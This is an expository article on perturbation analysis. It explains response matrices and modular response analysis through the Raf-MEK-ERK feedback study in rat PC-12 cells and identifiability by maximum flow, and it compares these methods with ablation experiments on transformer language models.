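# Inferring functional modules in neural networks from their responses to perturbation

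## Perturbations, response matrices and modules

Perturbation analysis is a way of working out how a complex system is organised. An experimenter alters one part, measures how the others respond, restores the system and moves on to the next. The experimenter records the responses in a table and uses it to try to infer which parts work together and which act on which. Systems biologists have used this approach on living cells since about 2000, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now run similarly designed experiments on language models.

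A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to one part of a system, or to its input or training data, made to see what else changes. In a cell, it might mean blocking one protein with a drug. In a neural network, it is often an *ablation*, in which the researcher removes one component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average or other substitute value.

### Cells and transformers

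Cells respond to their surroundings through networks of molecules. A hormone or growth factor binds to a receptor in the cell membrane, the receptor activates a protein inside the cell, and that protein activates the next. Many proteins in these chains are kinases, enzymes that raise or lower another protein's activity by attaching a phosphate group to it. The kinases form lines and branches that run from the membrane to the nucleus and back, according to *Complexity in cancer biology*. In the nucleus, the signal reaches transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of particular genes. Some of those genes encode other transcription factors, so genes also regulate one another.

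Biologists draw all this as a graph, with molecules as points and influences as arrows. In *A methodology for the structural and functional analysis*, Klamt, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2006) developed ways to list every signalling path between two molecules in such a graph, and every feedback cycle, in which a molecule influences itself through others. Under constant conditions a cell often settles into a *steady state*, where each molecule is produced as fast as it is removed, so its amount stays the same. Many perturbation experiments compare the steady states before and after the change.

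A *transformer* is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The MLP consists of many small units called neurons.

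No component overwrites the vector. Each one reads it and adds its own output, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a plain sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after two layers is

h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

where h₀ is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. The sum makes ablation easy: a researcher can subtract one head's output and let the rest of the network run.

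Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what each component computes, to lower the *loss*. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. The average loss over a large body of text measures how well the network predicts, and a rise in this average after an ablation roughly measures the damage.

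### Why use responses when the weights are open?

Biologists infer the wiring of a cell because they cannot look it up, whereas neural-network researchers have every weight and can rerun the network as often as their budget allows. Inferring anything from the network's responses may therefore seem odd.

A network's weights do not show which computations matter on real data. An attention head uses the residual stream to compute how much each position should draw on the others, so its output depends on the text as much as on the weights. The same head may have a large effect on one text and almost none on another, and its weights do not show how often each kind of text occurs. Two heads may also add opposite amounts to the stream and cancel out. Similarly, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Embryology of a Language Model* that a small change in a network's weights could improve its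 predictions on computer code, worsen them on poetry, and leave the average loss almost unchanged.

The other reason is that a full account of a network's mechanisms has proved hard to get. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team has shifted its focus to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the worry that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a similar shift at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

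Barez and colleagues describe the obstacles to a full account. Much of the work they survey looks for *circuits*, subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers think are responsible for a particular behaviour. Finding one pathway that contributes to a behaviour does not rule out others, so the explanation may be incomplete without anyone noticing. The methods also scale poorly. Most explain why the network produced one particular token, whereas many behaviours of interest unfold over long stretches of text.

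Some researchers think the pessimism is premature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated functions had ordinary and mostly fixable causes. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, but it has some experimental support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

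If these results hold up, experimenters will have better parts to perturb, but they will still need to run the experiments. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons partly by what makes them fire, so their selection already used responses to data. Even with a clear description of every neuron, experimenters would not know which neurons work together.

### The response matrix

Take three parts, A, B and C. A acts on B, B acts on C, and there are no other connections. Raising A by one unit raises B by 0.5, and raising B by one unit raises C by 0.8. An experimenter who knows none of this raises each part by one unit in turn and writes down what happens:

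| | A raised by 1 | B raised by 1 | C raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Response of B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Response of C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The responses form a *response matrix*, R, whose entry R_ij is the response of part i to a perturbation of part j. Each column therefore records one experiment, and each row is the response profile of one part.

The 0.4 in the bottom row is a *total effect*, which is the whole change in C, through every path, after the experimenter perturbs A. Here the only path runs through B, and the strengths along it multiply (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). A *direct effect* is the change that one part causes in another while the experimenter holds all remaining parts fixed. When B is fixed, raising A does not change C, so the direct effect of A on C is zero. Biologists often call a total effect a "global response coefficient" and a direct effect a "local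 response coefficient", written r_ij.

Biologists can rarely hold all the other parts of a living cell fixed, so they have to calculate direct effects from total ones. In the chain, they would subtract the effect that goes through B from A's total effect on C, which gives 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. *Modular response analysis* does the equivalent for a whole network by inverting the response matrix. In a transformer, by contrast, a researcher can freeze the outputs of all the other components at their old values and measure the direct effect.

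### Grouping and wiring

People use response matrices for two different purposes. *Grouping* means sorting parts into modules by the similarity of their response profiles, with no claim about who acts on whom. *Wiring* is the set of direct connections between parts, with their direction, sign and strength. An answer to one of these problems is not an answer to the other, as a small example shows. Suppose an experimenter can perturb two regulators, P and Q, and measures three genes:

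| | P raised by 1 | Q raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Response of X | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Response of Y | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Response of Z | 0 | 0.6 |

X and Y have identical profiles, so any sensible grouping method puts them together and leaves Z out. But several wirings could produce this table. P and Q might each act separately on X and on Y, with no connection between the two genes. Or P and Q might act on X alone, and each unit of change in X might change Y by one unit in the same direction. Q might even act on X only through Z. If Q raises Z by 0.6 and each unit of Z lowers X by 0.5, the effect on X is again −0.3. In that case, X and Z are directly connected even though their profiles are very different.

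The word *module* can be confusing here because it has two common working definitions. Most biologists would agree that a module is a set of interacting molecules with a function separable from that of other modules, but, as *Network Biology Approach to Complex Diseases* acknowledges, there is no unique way to express this mathematically. Under the dense-connection definition, a module is a group of parts with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. Under the similar-response definition, it is a group of parts that respond alike, such as genes whose activity rises and falls together across conditions. Finding dense-connection modules requires a map of the connections, while similar-response modules can be found from the response matrix alone.

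Both definitions have known weaknesses. *Module-Based Analysis of Robustness Tradeoffs in the Heat Shock Response System*, a study of how cells cope with heat, objects to any definition based on isolation, because regulatory modules are not necessarily isolated from the rest of the cell and most would stop working if they were. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* grants that modules based on shared variation are a fair guide to function, since traits with related functions tend to vary together. But these modules do not explain what causes the traits to vary together.

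Wang and colleagues explicitly apply the similar-response definition to neural networks. They start from a general method used in physics and biology, which is to expose a system to a set of stimuli, measure a set of observables after each one, and look in the resulting matrix for things that vary together. Biologists find gene modules this way. By the same "guilt-by-association" logic, Wang and colleagues propose looking for groups of attention heads that respond in a coordinated way to changes in the data. They measure these responses with the *susceptibility*, which is roughly a head's first-order response to a small shift in the data. They regard this as a principled method for discovering what the heads compute together.

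The gene analogy supports a somewhat weaker claim, that coordinated responses are a good reason to investigate a group of heads. Two heads with matching profiles may pass information to each other, or they may both depend on some earlier head and not interact at all. Showing that the members of a group form a circuit requires a different experiment.

### How the reading can fail

At least three wirings fit the table for X, Y and Z, and repeating the same two experiments would not help to choose between them. A connection is *identifiable* if noise-free data from the same experiments would determine it uniquely, and the possible connection from X to Y is not identifiable here. A new kind of perturbation, raising X alone, would show whether Y responds. The number of possible wirings grows exponentially as systems get larger. Ten genes have 90 possible directed connections, each of which may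 be present or absent, so there are 2⁹⁰ possible wirings, or about 10²⁷. Knapp and Kaderali (2013), in *Reconstruction of Cellular Signal Transduction Networks Using Perturbation Assays and Linear Programming*, name this growth as one of the main problems in inferring networks from perturbation experiments. Identifiability is also a problem in research on neural networks, where Barez and colleagues note that the circuits found by current methods can be difficult to validate for it.

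Noise is a separate problem, and it affects inferred wiring especially badly because the calculation subtracts numbers of similar size. Suppose each measurement in the A–B–C chain is off by 10%, giving 0.44 for A's effect on C, 0.45 for A's effect on B and 0.72 for B's effect on C. The calculated direct effect of A on C is then 0.44 − 0.45 × 0.72, or about 0.12. The true value is zero, so modest errors have created a spurious connection more than a quarter as strong as the total effect. Grouping tends to suffer less because comparing two long profiles averages over many measurements. A stronger perturbation would raise the signal above the noise, but the calculation assumes that parts respond in proportion to the perturbation, and they may stop doing so when it is stronger.

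Feedback and hidden coupling can obscure the wiring even when the measurements are good. Suppose A raises B one for one, and B lowers A one for one. A push that would raise A by one unit on its own then raises it by only half a unit, because the resulting rise in B lowers A, so A looks half as sensitive as it is. Hidden coupling arises when parts influence each other through something that nobody measured. For example, two proteins may compete for the same enzyme, so adding more of one changes the activity of the other even though no arrow in the diagram joins them. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* argues that natural biomolecular systems have no independent components, since different pathways commonly share molecules. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, because information runs only from earlier layers to later ones. But every ablation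 changes the input to the layers that follow, and later components sometimes compensate for the loss of an earlier one. This *self-repair* can make an important head look dispensable.

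## Growth-factor signalling in rat cells: direct connections from total responses

Feedback can hide a cell's wiring, but sometimes biologists want to find the feedback itself, as in PC-12 cells. These cells descend from a tumour of the rat adrenal gland and serve as a model of how nerve cells develop. If researchers add epidermal growth factor (EGF), the cells divide. If they add nerve growth factor (NGF), the cells *differentiate*, which here means that they stop dividing, flatten and grow long projections. The two factors bind to different receptors, but both signals pass through the same chain of three kinases, in which Raf activates MEK and MEK activates ERK. Biologists wanted to know how one chain could lead to two different fates.

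EGF activates ERK briefly, whereas NGF keeps it active. *Growth factor-induced MAPK network topology shapes Erk response determining PC-12 cell fate* (Santos, Verveer and Bastiaens, 2007) describes one proposal for how a cell could distinguish the two signals, in which ERK stabilises the products of certain fast-responding genes only if its activity lasts. This proposal doesn't explain what controls the duration. Other researchers had suggested that it depends on how the cell shuts down each receptor, or on differences in the regulators of small proteins upstream of Raf. Santos and colleagues suspected that EGF and NGF produce different feedback from ERK to the earlier kinases.

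To test this, they needed the direct effects between the kinases but could measure only total effects. They used modular response analysis (MRA), which Kholodenko, Kiyatkin and colleagues had introduced in *Untangling the wires* (2002). That paper tested the method on simulated responses from two models, one of this type of cascade and one of a gene network.

### The root in metabolic control analysis

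*Untangling the signalling wires* (Kholodenko, 2007), a commentary on the PC-12 study, explains that MRA grew out of *metabolic control analysis*, an older theory about networks of reactions that convert one substance into another. That theory uses two kinds of sensitivity, which correspond to direct and total effects. An *elasticity* is the direct effect: the change in one reaction's rate when the concentration of one substance changes and everything else stays fixed. A *response coefficient* is the total effect: the change in a steady-state concentration after a perturbation has spread through the whole network.

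Hofmeyr (2001), in *Metabolic control analysis in a nutshell*, derives the relation between them, building on work by Kacser and Burns and by Heinrich and Rapoport. In the simplest case it reads

S = −M⁻¹E

where S holds the total responses of the concentrations, M holds the effect of each concentration on the rate at which every concentration changes, and E holds the immediate effects of the perturbations on those rates. M⁻¹ is the inverse of M, the matrix that gives ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere when multiplied by M. A biochemist who knows the local sensitivities can therefore calculate the total responses, and one who has measured the total responses can work backwards.

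Working backwards from responses to connections is easier in metabolism because biochemists usually know which reaction makes or consumes which substance. Sontag, Kiyatkin and Kholodenko (2004), in *Inferring dynamic architecture of cellular networks using time series of gene expression*, point out that nobody has this information for signalling and gene networks. MRA does not need it. The experimenter divides the network into modules that influence one another without exchanging material, and describes each module by a single measured activity.

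The experimenter chooses these modules in advance, as groups of molecules that perform a task together. Despite its name, MRA finds only the connections between modules.

### From total effects to direct effects

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the activities of Raf, MEK and ERK. In each module the experimenter can change one quantity, such as the total amount of the protein. Call these quantities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Each activity changes at a rate that depends on all three activities and on the module's own p:

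dx_i/dt = f_i(x₁, x₂, x₃, p_i)

Nobody has to know the functions f_i. The experimenter only has to know that each p appears in just one of them.

At steady state, all three rates are zero. Suppose the experimenter lowers the amount of MEK or ERK and waits for the cell to settle. The activities have changed, but Raf's rate is zero again, so the effects of those changes on Raf's rate must cancel. For small changes the effects are proportional to the changes, which gives

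F₁₁Δx₁ + F₁₂Δx₂ + F₁₃Δx₃ = 0

Here Δx₂ is the change in MEK's activity, and F₁₂ is the change in Raf's rate per unit of change in MEK when nothing else changes (the partial derivative ∂f₁/∂x₂). Solving for the change in Raf gives

Δx₁ = r₁₂Δx₂ + r₁₃Δx₃

with r₁₂ = −F₁₂/F₁₁ and r₁₃ = −F₁₃/F₁₁. The coefficient r₁₂ is the direct effect of MEK on Raf. It is the distance Raf would move if MEK rose by one unit, ERK stayed fixed and Raf had time to settle.

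In practice, biologists use fractional changes, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in one module raises the other by 0.5%. The algebra is the same, and the coefficients don't depend on the arbitrary units of each measurement.

If the experimenter perturbs Raf itself, the equation for Raf has one more term, P₁. This is the change that the perturbation would cause in Raf if MEK and ERK stayed fixed. Three modules and three experiments give nine equations, which fit into one matrix equation:

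rR = −P

R is the response matrix, and r contains the direct effects, with −1 along its diagonal to account for each module's own change. P contains the three direct pushes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each perturbation acts directly on only one module.

Jimenez-Dominguez, Ravel and colleagues (2021), in *An R package for generic modular response analysis*, solve this equation in two steps. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of R gives r = −PR⁻¹, so each row of r is the same row of R⁻¹ multiplied by an unknown number. But the diagonal entries of r are all −1, and this determines the unknown numbers: P_i must be 1 divided by the i-th diagonal entry of R⁻¹. The result is

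r = −[dg(R⁻¹)]⁻¹R⁻¹

where dg keeps the diagonal of a matrix and replaces everything else with zeros. In practical terms, the experimenter inverts the response matrix, divides each row by its own diagonal entry and reverses all the signs.

The sizes of the perturbations cancel out, so they don't have to be measured, which Sontag and colleagues note would be difficult if not impossible inside a living cell. They cancel because a stronger perturbation of ERK multiplies the whole ERK column of R by the same factor. This divides the whole ERK row of R⁻¹ by that factor, including its diagonal entry, so dividing the row by its diagonal entry gives the same answer.

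Multiplying f₁ by ten would make Raf respond ten times faster without changing any steady state. Steady-state measurements can therefore determine the ratios F₁₂/F₁₁ and F₁₃/F₁₁, but not the F's themselves. This means MRA gives the relative strength of each connection without its speed. Sontag and colleagues show that measurements over time can supply the missing scale.

### A three-protein example

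Suppose that the true wiring has three connections. Raf activates MEK with strength 1, MEK activates ERK with strength 1, and ERK inhibits Raf with strength −0.5. An experimenter who does not know this pushes each protein up by one unit in turn and records the total responses:

| | Push on Raf | Push on MEK | Push on ERK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of Raf | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Response of MEK | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
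| Response of ERK | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The push on Raf raises it by only 2/3 because of feedback. MEK and ERK rise by the same amount as Raf, and ERK then lowers Raf by half that amount, so Raf's final rise x satisfies x = 1 − x/2. The push on MEK raises ERK, which inhibits Raf, so Raf falls by 1/3 even though MEK has no direct effect on it. All nine entries are non-zero, so drawing an arrow for each response would give six arrows between the proteins, twice the true number.

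The inverse of this matrix is much simpler:

| R⁻¹ | Raf | MEK | ERK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raf | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MEK | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| ERK | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Every diagonal entry is already 1, so the experimenter only has to reverse the signs. The Raf row becomes −1, 0, −0.5, so MEK has no direct effect on Raf and ERK has an effect of −0.5. The other two rows show that Raf activates MEK and MEK activates ERK, with zeros for the two remaining pairs.

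We can also work out the Raf row by hand from the two experiments that do not perturb Raf directly. The push on MEK gives −1/3 = (2/3)r₁₂ + (2/3)r₁₃, and the push on ERK gives −1/3 = −(1/3)r₁₂ + (2/3)r₁₃. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r₁₂ = 0, so r₁₃ = −0.5.

Suppose the experimenter had lowered ERK instead of raising it, with a push 40% as strong. The ERK column would then be 2/15, 2/15, −4/15, and the ERK row of the inverse would be 0, 2.5, −2.5. Dividing by −2.5 and reversing the signs gives 0, 1, −1, as before. The experimenter therefore does not need to know the strength or direction of the push.

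### Assumptions

MRA requires a steady state both before and after each perturbation. Kahn adds in *Introduction to Modular Response Analysis* that each module must have a steady state that is stable on its own, since a direct effect describes where one module settles while the others stay fixed. A cell may settle more than once, because signalling proteins respond within minutes and gene activity follows later. *Modeling unveils sex differences of signaling networks in mouse embryonic stem cells* used 30-minute perturbations, which were long enough for the signalling proteins to settle without extensive changes in gene activity.

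The changes must also be small enough for the responses to be roughly proportional to them. In *Network reconstruction based on quasi-steady state data*, Sontag (2007) simulated a network of two genes and estimated the strength of a connection. The estimate was wrong by just under 5% when he raised a parameter by 25%, by less than 9% when he raised it by 50%, and by about 15% when he doubled it. Those figures come from one easy, noise-free example, and real experiments often involve larger changes. *Inference of a three-gene network underpinning epidermal stem cell development*, for instance, applies a modified version of MRA to worms with mutated genes, whose remaining function it puts at 25% or 0.01% of normal.

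The formula requires, for each module, a perturbation that acts directly on that module alone. A drug that directly inhibited both Raf and MEK would put a non-zero entry off the diagonal of P, and the formula would give wrong answers. The row-by-row calculation is less demanding. Finding the connections into Raf takes two independent perturbations that do not act directly on Raf, though each may act on both MEK and ERK. The experimenter must still know which modules each perturbation does not act on directly, and the response matrix does not provide this information. When some modules have no usable perturbation, the data may leave some connections undetermined.

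The experimenter must also measure every module that communicates with the others, though an unmeasured protein does not necessarily spoil the result. In the A–B–C chain above, an experimenter who never measured B would find a "direct" effect of 0.4 from A to C, which correctly describes the route through B. *Untangling the wires* treats this as a strength of the method, since it can find functional connections even when some components are unknown. "Direct" in MRA therefore means "through no other measured module", so an arrow between two proteins does not show that they touch.

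Finally, the modules must be *insulated*, so that a perturbation of one module does not directly change another. This can fail when proteins from two modules bind in a complex. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* (Lill, Rukhlenko and colleagues, 2019) shows that when active MEK binds to ERK, a change in the total amount of ERK acts immediately on both modules. This particularly matters for Raf, MEK and ERK, because experimenters usually perturb these proteins by changing their amounts.

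### How a whole module becomes one number

A real module contains many kinds of molecule. ERK, for example, exists in two very similar versions, ERK1 and ERK2, each with several phosphorylated forms, and various enzymes add and remove the phosphate groups. Measuring all of these would be impractical, but at steady state the experimenter can leave out a module's internal parts, because the modules' outputs and the p's determine their values.

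Suppose that a module receives an input U and contains a hidden protein H and a measured output X. A 1% rise in U raises H by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in H raises X by 0.6%. With no other influences, the module would respond to U with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If X also inhibits H with strength −0.4, then X = 0.6 × (0.5U − 0.4X), where U and X stand for percentage changes, so X is about 0.24U. Someone who measures only U and X will find this connection of 0.24, which includes the effects of the hidden protein and the feedback, without needing any information about either.

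Lill and colleagues do the same for modules in general. They write each internal concentration as a function of the modules' outputs and the parameters, and substitute these functions into the equations for the outputs. This leaves one equation per module, in the form that the derivation of MRA needs. The substitution requires the internal concentrations to be at steady state too, so it is not valid for a module whose measured output has stopped changing while its internal concentrations are still changing.

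A module's output still has to be the quantity through which it acts on the other modules. Jimenez-Dominguez and colleagues studied the estrogen receptor, a protein that controls genes once estrogen binds to it. As its output, they measured the activity of an added gene that responds to the active receptor. Measuring the RNA from which cells make the receptor would not have distinguished receptors bound to estrogen from unbound ones, and only the bound ones affect the rest of the network.

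### Feedback under EGF and NGF

Santos and colleagues treated Raf, MEK and ERK as three modules. They perturbed each module with small interfering RNAs, short RNA molecules that make a cell produce less of a chosen protein. Because similar proteins might compensate for each other's loss, the researchers reduced them in pairs: Raf-1 with B-Raf, MEK1 with MEK2, and ERK1 with ERK2. They then added a growth factor and used antibodies to measure phosphorylation of Raf-1, MEK1/2 and ERK1/2 at sites that reflect each kinase's activity.

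They took measurements 5 minutes after adding EGF, when ERK activity was at its peak, and 5 and 15 minutes after adding NGF. ERK activity was stable at the 15-minute point. Each condition had four sets of data, more than the minimum for solving the equations, so the team looked for the direct effects that fitted all four sets best. To see how noise affected the answer, they drew a million random versions of the measurements and repeated the calculation for each. The ranges below cover the middle 68% of the results:

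| Direct effect | EGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raf on MEK | 0.78 to 1.52 | 1.01 to 3.02 | 2.97 to 9.11 |
| MEK on ERK | 0.88 to 1.10 | 0.47 to 1.59 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| ERK on Raf | −0.88 to −0.32 | 0.16 to 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| ERK on MEK | −0.79 to −0.07 | −1.41 to −0.17 | −5.85 to −1.59 |
| Raf on ERK | −0.02 to 0.21 | −0.45 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 1.43 |
| MEK on Raf | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.26 | −0.27 to −0.07 |

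The familiar cascade from Raf to MEK to ERK appears under both growth factors, as does a negative feedback from ERK to MEK. However, the effect of ERK on Raf is negative under EGF (about −0.53) and positive under NGF (about 0.25 after 5 minutes and 0.40 after 15). This effect was negative in about 96% of the simulated results under EGF and positive in almost all of those under NGF. These proportions account for measurement noise, but not for the possibility that an assumption of MRA was wrong.

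The new wiring could explain the timing of ERK activity. Under EGF, active ERK reduces the signal that activates it, so its activity soon falls. Under NGF, active ERK increases that signal and can sustain its own activity. The negative arrow from ERK to Raf seems to run through a protein outside the three-module network. Santos and colleagues attribute it to an effect of ERK on SOS, which they did not measure.

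The total responses also show the sign of the feedback, if one already knows the order of the cascade. According to the main text, reducing ERK raised Raf activity under EGF and lowered it under NGF. In the supplement, the signs are reversed. Raf falls in all four ERK experiments listed for EGF and rises in three of the four listed for 15 minutes of NGF. Swapping the labels of those two blocks would restore agreement with the main text, so a labelling error seems likely. Anyone repeating the calculation would need to check this first, because the labels determine which feedback is attributed to which growth factor.

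Other features of the experiment also fit the assumptions poorly. Some responses in the supplement correspond to a fall in activity of about 90%, which is not a small change. The interfering RNAs take days to work, so the cells may have adjusted the activity of other genes before they received the growth factor. The team reduced both Raf-1 and B-Raf but measured only Raf-1, which could explain the apparent direct effect of Raf on ERK after 15 minutes of NGF. Santos and colleagues suggest that B-Raf may be the main form of Raf in the NGF pathway, and an effect of B-Raf that did not show up in the Raf-1 measurement would look like Raf acting on ERK without going through MEK.

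The EGF measurements also come from a peak rather than a steady state. Sontag argues that MRA can still work. The equation for Raf requires only that Raf's own rate of change be zero, which it is for a moment at its peak, whatever the other proteins are doing. An experimenter can therefore find the direct effects on Raf from measurements made when Raf peaks, and those on ERK from measurements made when ERK peaks. Any hidden parts must also be momentarily steady at the same time; otherwise, Sontag sees no reason for the method to work.

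This defence only partly covers the EGF experiment. Santos and colleagues chose the 5-minute point because ERK peaked then, but the effect of ERK on Raf comes from the equation for Raf, so Raf needs to be at its peak. They report that Raf-1 and MEK activity followed a similar course to that of ERK, which makes it plausible that Raf was at its peak too. Sontag's proof also compares the peak in normal cells with the peak in perturbed cells, which may come earlier or later, while Santos and colleagues measured both groups of cells at a fixed time. The argument for negative feedback under EGF is therefore looser than the argument for positive feedback after 15 minutes of NGF.

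### Changing the feedback

The team checked predictions from the inferred wiring without using MRA. If ERK sustains Raf activity under NGF, then blocking MEK, which activates ERK, should make Raf activity fade, and it did. Positive feedback can also make a system *bistable*, meaning that it can rest in either of two states, here with ERK off or fully on. Whether it does so depends on the strength of the feedback and on enzyme properties that are hard to measure, so Santos and colleagues looked for the two states directly.

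They measured active ERK in about 100,000 individual cells at each dose of growth factor. As they increased EGF, ERK activity rose gradually across the population. Above a certain dose of NGF, the cells split into two groups, one with little active ERK and one with a lot, with few cells in between. When they neutralised EGF with an antibody, ERK activity fell almost to zero, but when they neutralised NGF the same way, 38% of it remained. About 40% also remained when they blocked the NGF receptor, as long as they waited until ERK was fully active.

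These results support the positive feedback, but they complicate the calculation used to infer it. The antibody measurements behind the response matrix average over a population of cells. If reducing a protein moves some cells from the "on" group to the "off" group, the average changes even though neither state has moved. MRA is derived for small shifts around one steady state, so the connection strengths calculated under NGF may partly reflect how many cells switched, and the signs of the connections are probably more reliable than their strengths.

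The team then tried to swap the cells' fates. Earlier work had linked the kinase PKC to positive feedback from ERK to Raf. When Santos and colleagues blocked PKC and added NGF, ERK activity became brief and the cells divided, as if they had received EGF. When they activated PKC with the chemical PMA and added EGF, ERK activity lasted and the cells differentiated, as if they had received NGF. PMA alone did not make the cells differentiate. From these results the team concluded that PKC makes the feedback loop possible from outside, rather than being a link in it. The response matrix could not have shown whether PKC was part of the loop, because PKC was not among the measured modules.

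A third intervention reduced RKIP, a protein that interferes with Raf's activation of MEK and that PKC can act on. With less RKIP, EGF produced lasting ERK activity and differentiation. The team proposed that PKC removes RKIP from Raf-1 and so lets ERK phosphorylate Raf-1 directly, although Kholodenko cautioned that the molecular interactions behind both kinds of feedback still needed experimental work.

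The direct effects inferred by MRA describe how three kinases influence one another within minutes of a stimulus, and they would be the same whether or not the feedback influenced cell fate. The interventions changed cell fate in both directions by acting on proteins thought to control the feedback, which makes a causal link between feedback and fate much more likely. They also test the inference against an outcome that was not used in the calculation, the cells' fate two days later.

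Santos and colleagues tested the wiring less directly. They did not publish a response matrix for cells treated with PMA, the PKC blocker or the RNA against RKIP, so they inferred the change in feedback from the duration of ERK activity. But reducing RKIP, for example, might prolong ERK activity by strengthening the forward connection from Raf to MEK, without changing the feedback. Repeating the three perturbations in cells treated with both EGF and PMA would show whether the effect of ERK on Raf had changed from negative to positive.

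## Human signalling pathways: which connections a set of perturbations can determine

Santos and colleagues perturbed all three kinases in their network. In a larger pathway, biologists may have no suitable drug for some of the proteins, and they cannot delete a gene that the cell needs to survive. When perturbations are missing, some connections cannot be determined. *Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies* points out that repeating measurements or strengthening the other perturbations cannot make up for the missing ones.

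In *Identifiability and experimental design in perturbation studies* (2020), Gross and Blüthgen gave a method for finding which connection strengths an incomplete set of perturbations determines, and which perturbation to make next. They tested it on human pathways from KEGG, a public database of pathway maps. Groß explains in *Network Inference from Perturbation Data* (2020), the thesis that contains the study, that users of MRA could previously check identifiability only after collecting data, by refitting their model many times.

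### Counting equations

In a network of N parts, each part has up to N − 1 unknown incoming connections. As in the calculation for Raf, only perturbations that do not act directly on a part help determine its incoming connections, and each gives one equation. An experimenter with no other knowledge therefore needs N − 1 such perturbations for each part.

Take the Raf, MEK and ERK example again, but suppose that nobody can perturb MEK. Two experiments remain:

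| | Push on Raf | Push on ERK |
|---|---|---|
| Response of Raf | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Response of MEK | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Response of ERK | 2/3 | 2/3 |

For the connections into Raf, only the push on ERK counts. It gives

−1/3 = r₁₂(−1/3) + r₁₃(2/3)

where r₁₂ is the direct effect of MEK on Raf and r₁₃ is that of ERK. The true values, 0 and −0.5, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.5 and −0.25, and so do −1 and −1. MEK might therefore have no direct effect on Raf, activate it or inhibit it.

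The connections into ERK are also undetermined. Only the perturbation of Raf can be used for them, and it shows that the direct effects of Raf and MEK on ERK add up to 1. All of that could come from Raf and none from MEK. For the connections into MEK, both experiments can be used, and they give the correct values (1 from Raf and 0 from ERK). The lack of a perturbation of MEK therefore affects only the connections into Raf and ERK.

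Prior knowledge can replace the missing experiment. If a biologist knows that MEK does not act directly on Raf, then r₁₂ is 0 and r₁₃ must be −0.5. Gross and Blüthgen show that prior knowledge can replace perturbations in this way in general. To determine the connections into a part, the number of perturbations that do not act on it directly plus the number of incoming connections known to be absent must be at least N − 1.

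The knowledge has to be right, though. A biologist who wrongly assumed that ERK does not act on Raf would get r₁₂ = 1, a positive feedback from MEK instead of a negative one from ERK. This wrong answer would still be unique and fit the data perfectly.

### Independent routes

Having enough equations does not help if some of them repeat the others. Suppose a researcher knows that only A and B act directly on C, and wants to find the strengths of these two connections, whose true values are 0.6 and 0.4. A protein H acts on A with strength 1 and on B with strength 0.5. The researcher perturbs X and Y, two proteins that act only on H.

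These two perturbations can't determine the two unknowns, because X and Y reach A and B only through H, so A changes twice as much as B in both experiments. When H rises by 1, A rises by 1, B by 0.5 and C by 0.8. The first experiment gives r_CA + 0.5r_CB = 0.8, and the second gives a multiple of the same equation. The values r_CA = 0.8 and r_CB = 0, or r_CA = 0.4 and r_CB = 0.8, would fit as well as the true ones. The matrix of A's and B's responses has *rank* 1, meaning that it provides only one independent equation. Perturbing B directly would determine both strengths. If B rises by 1 while A stays the same, C rises by 0.4, so r_CB is 0.4 and the first equation then gives r_CA = 0.6.

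Gross and Blüthgen turned this reasoning into a general test, based on a standard problem in computer science called *maximum flow*. To examine the connections into a part i, the researcher takes the map of the network and does the following:

1. Add a source, with an arrow to every perturbation that does not act directly on i, and an arrow from each of these perturbations to its targets.
2. Add a sink, with an arrow from every part that may act directly on i.
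3. Allow each part and each perturbation to carry at most one unit, and find the largest total flow from source to sink.

The maximum flow is the number of routes that can run from the perturbations to the inputs of i without sharing any part. If it equals the number of possible incoming connections, the perturbations determine all of them. If it is smaller, the researcher can test each connection by deleting the arrow from its input to the sink. The data determine that connection if the maximum flow drops, and not otherwise. In the example, H lets only one unit through. That unit can still travel through B if A's arrow is deleted, or through A if B's arrow is deleted, so neither connection is identifiable. A direct perturbation of B opens a second route, which makes both identifiable.

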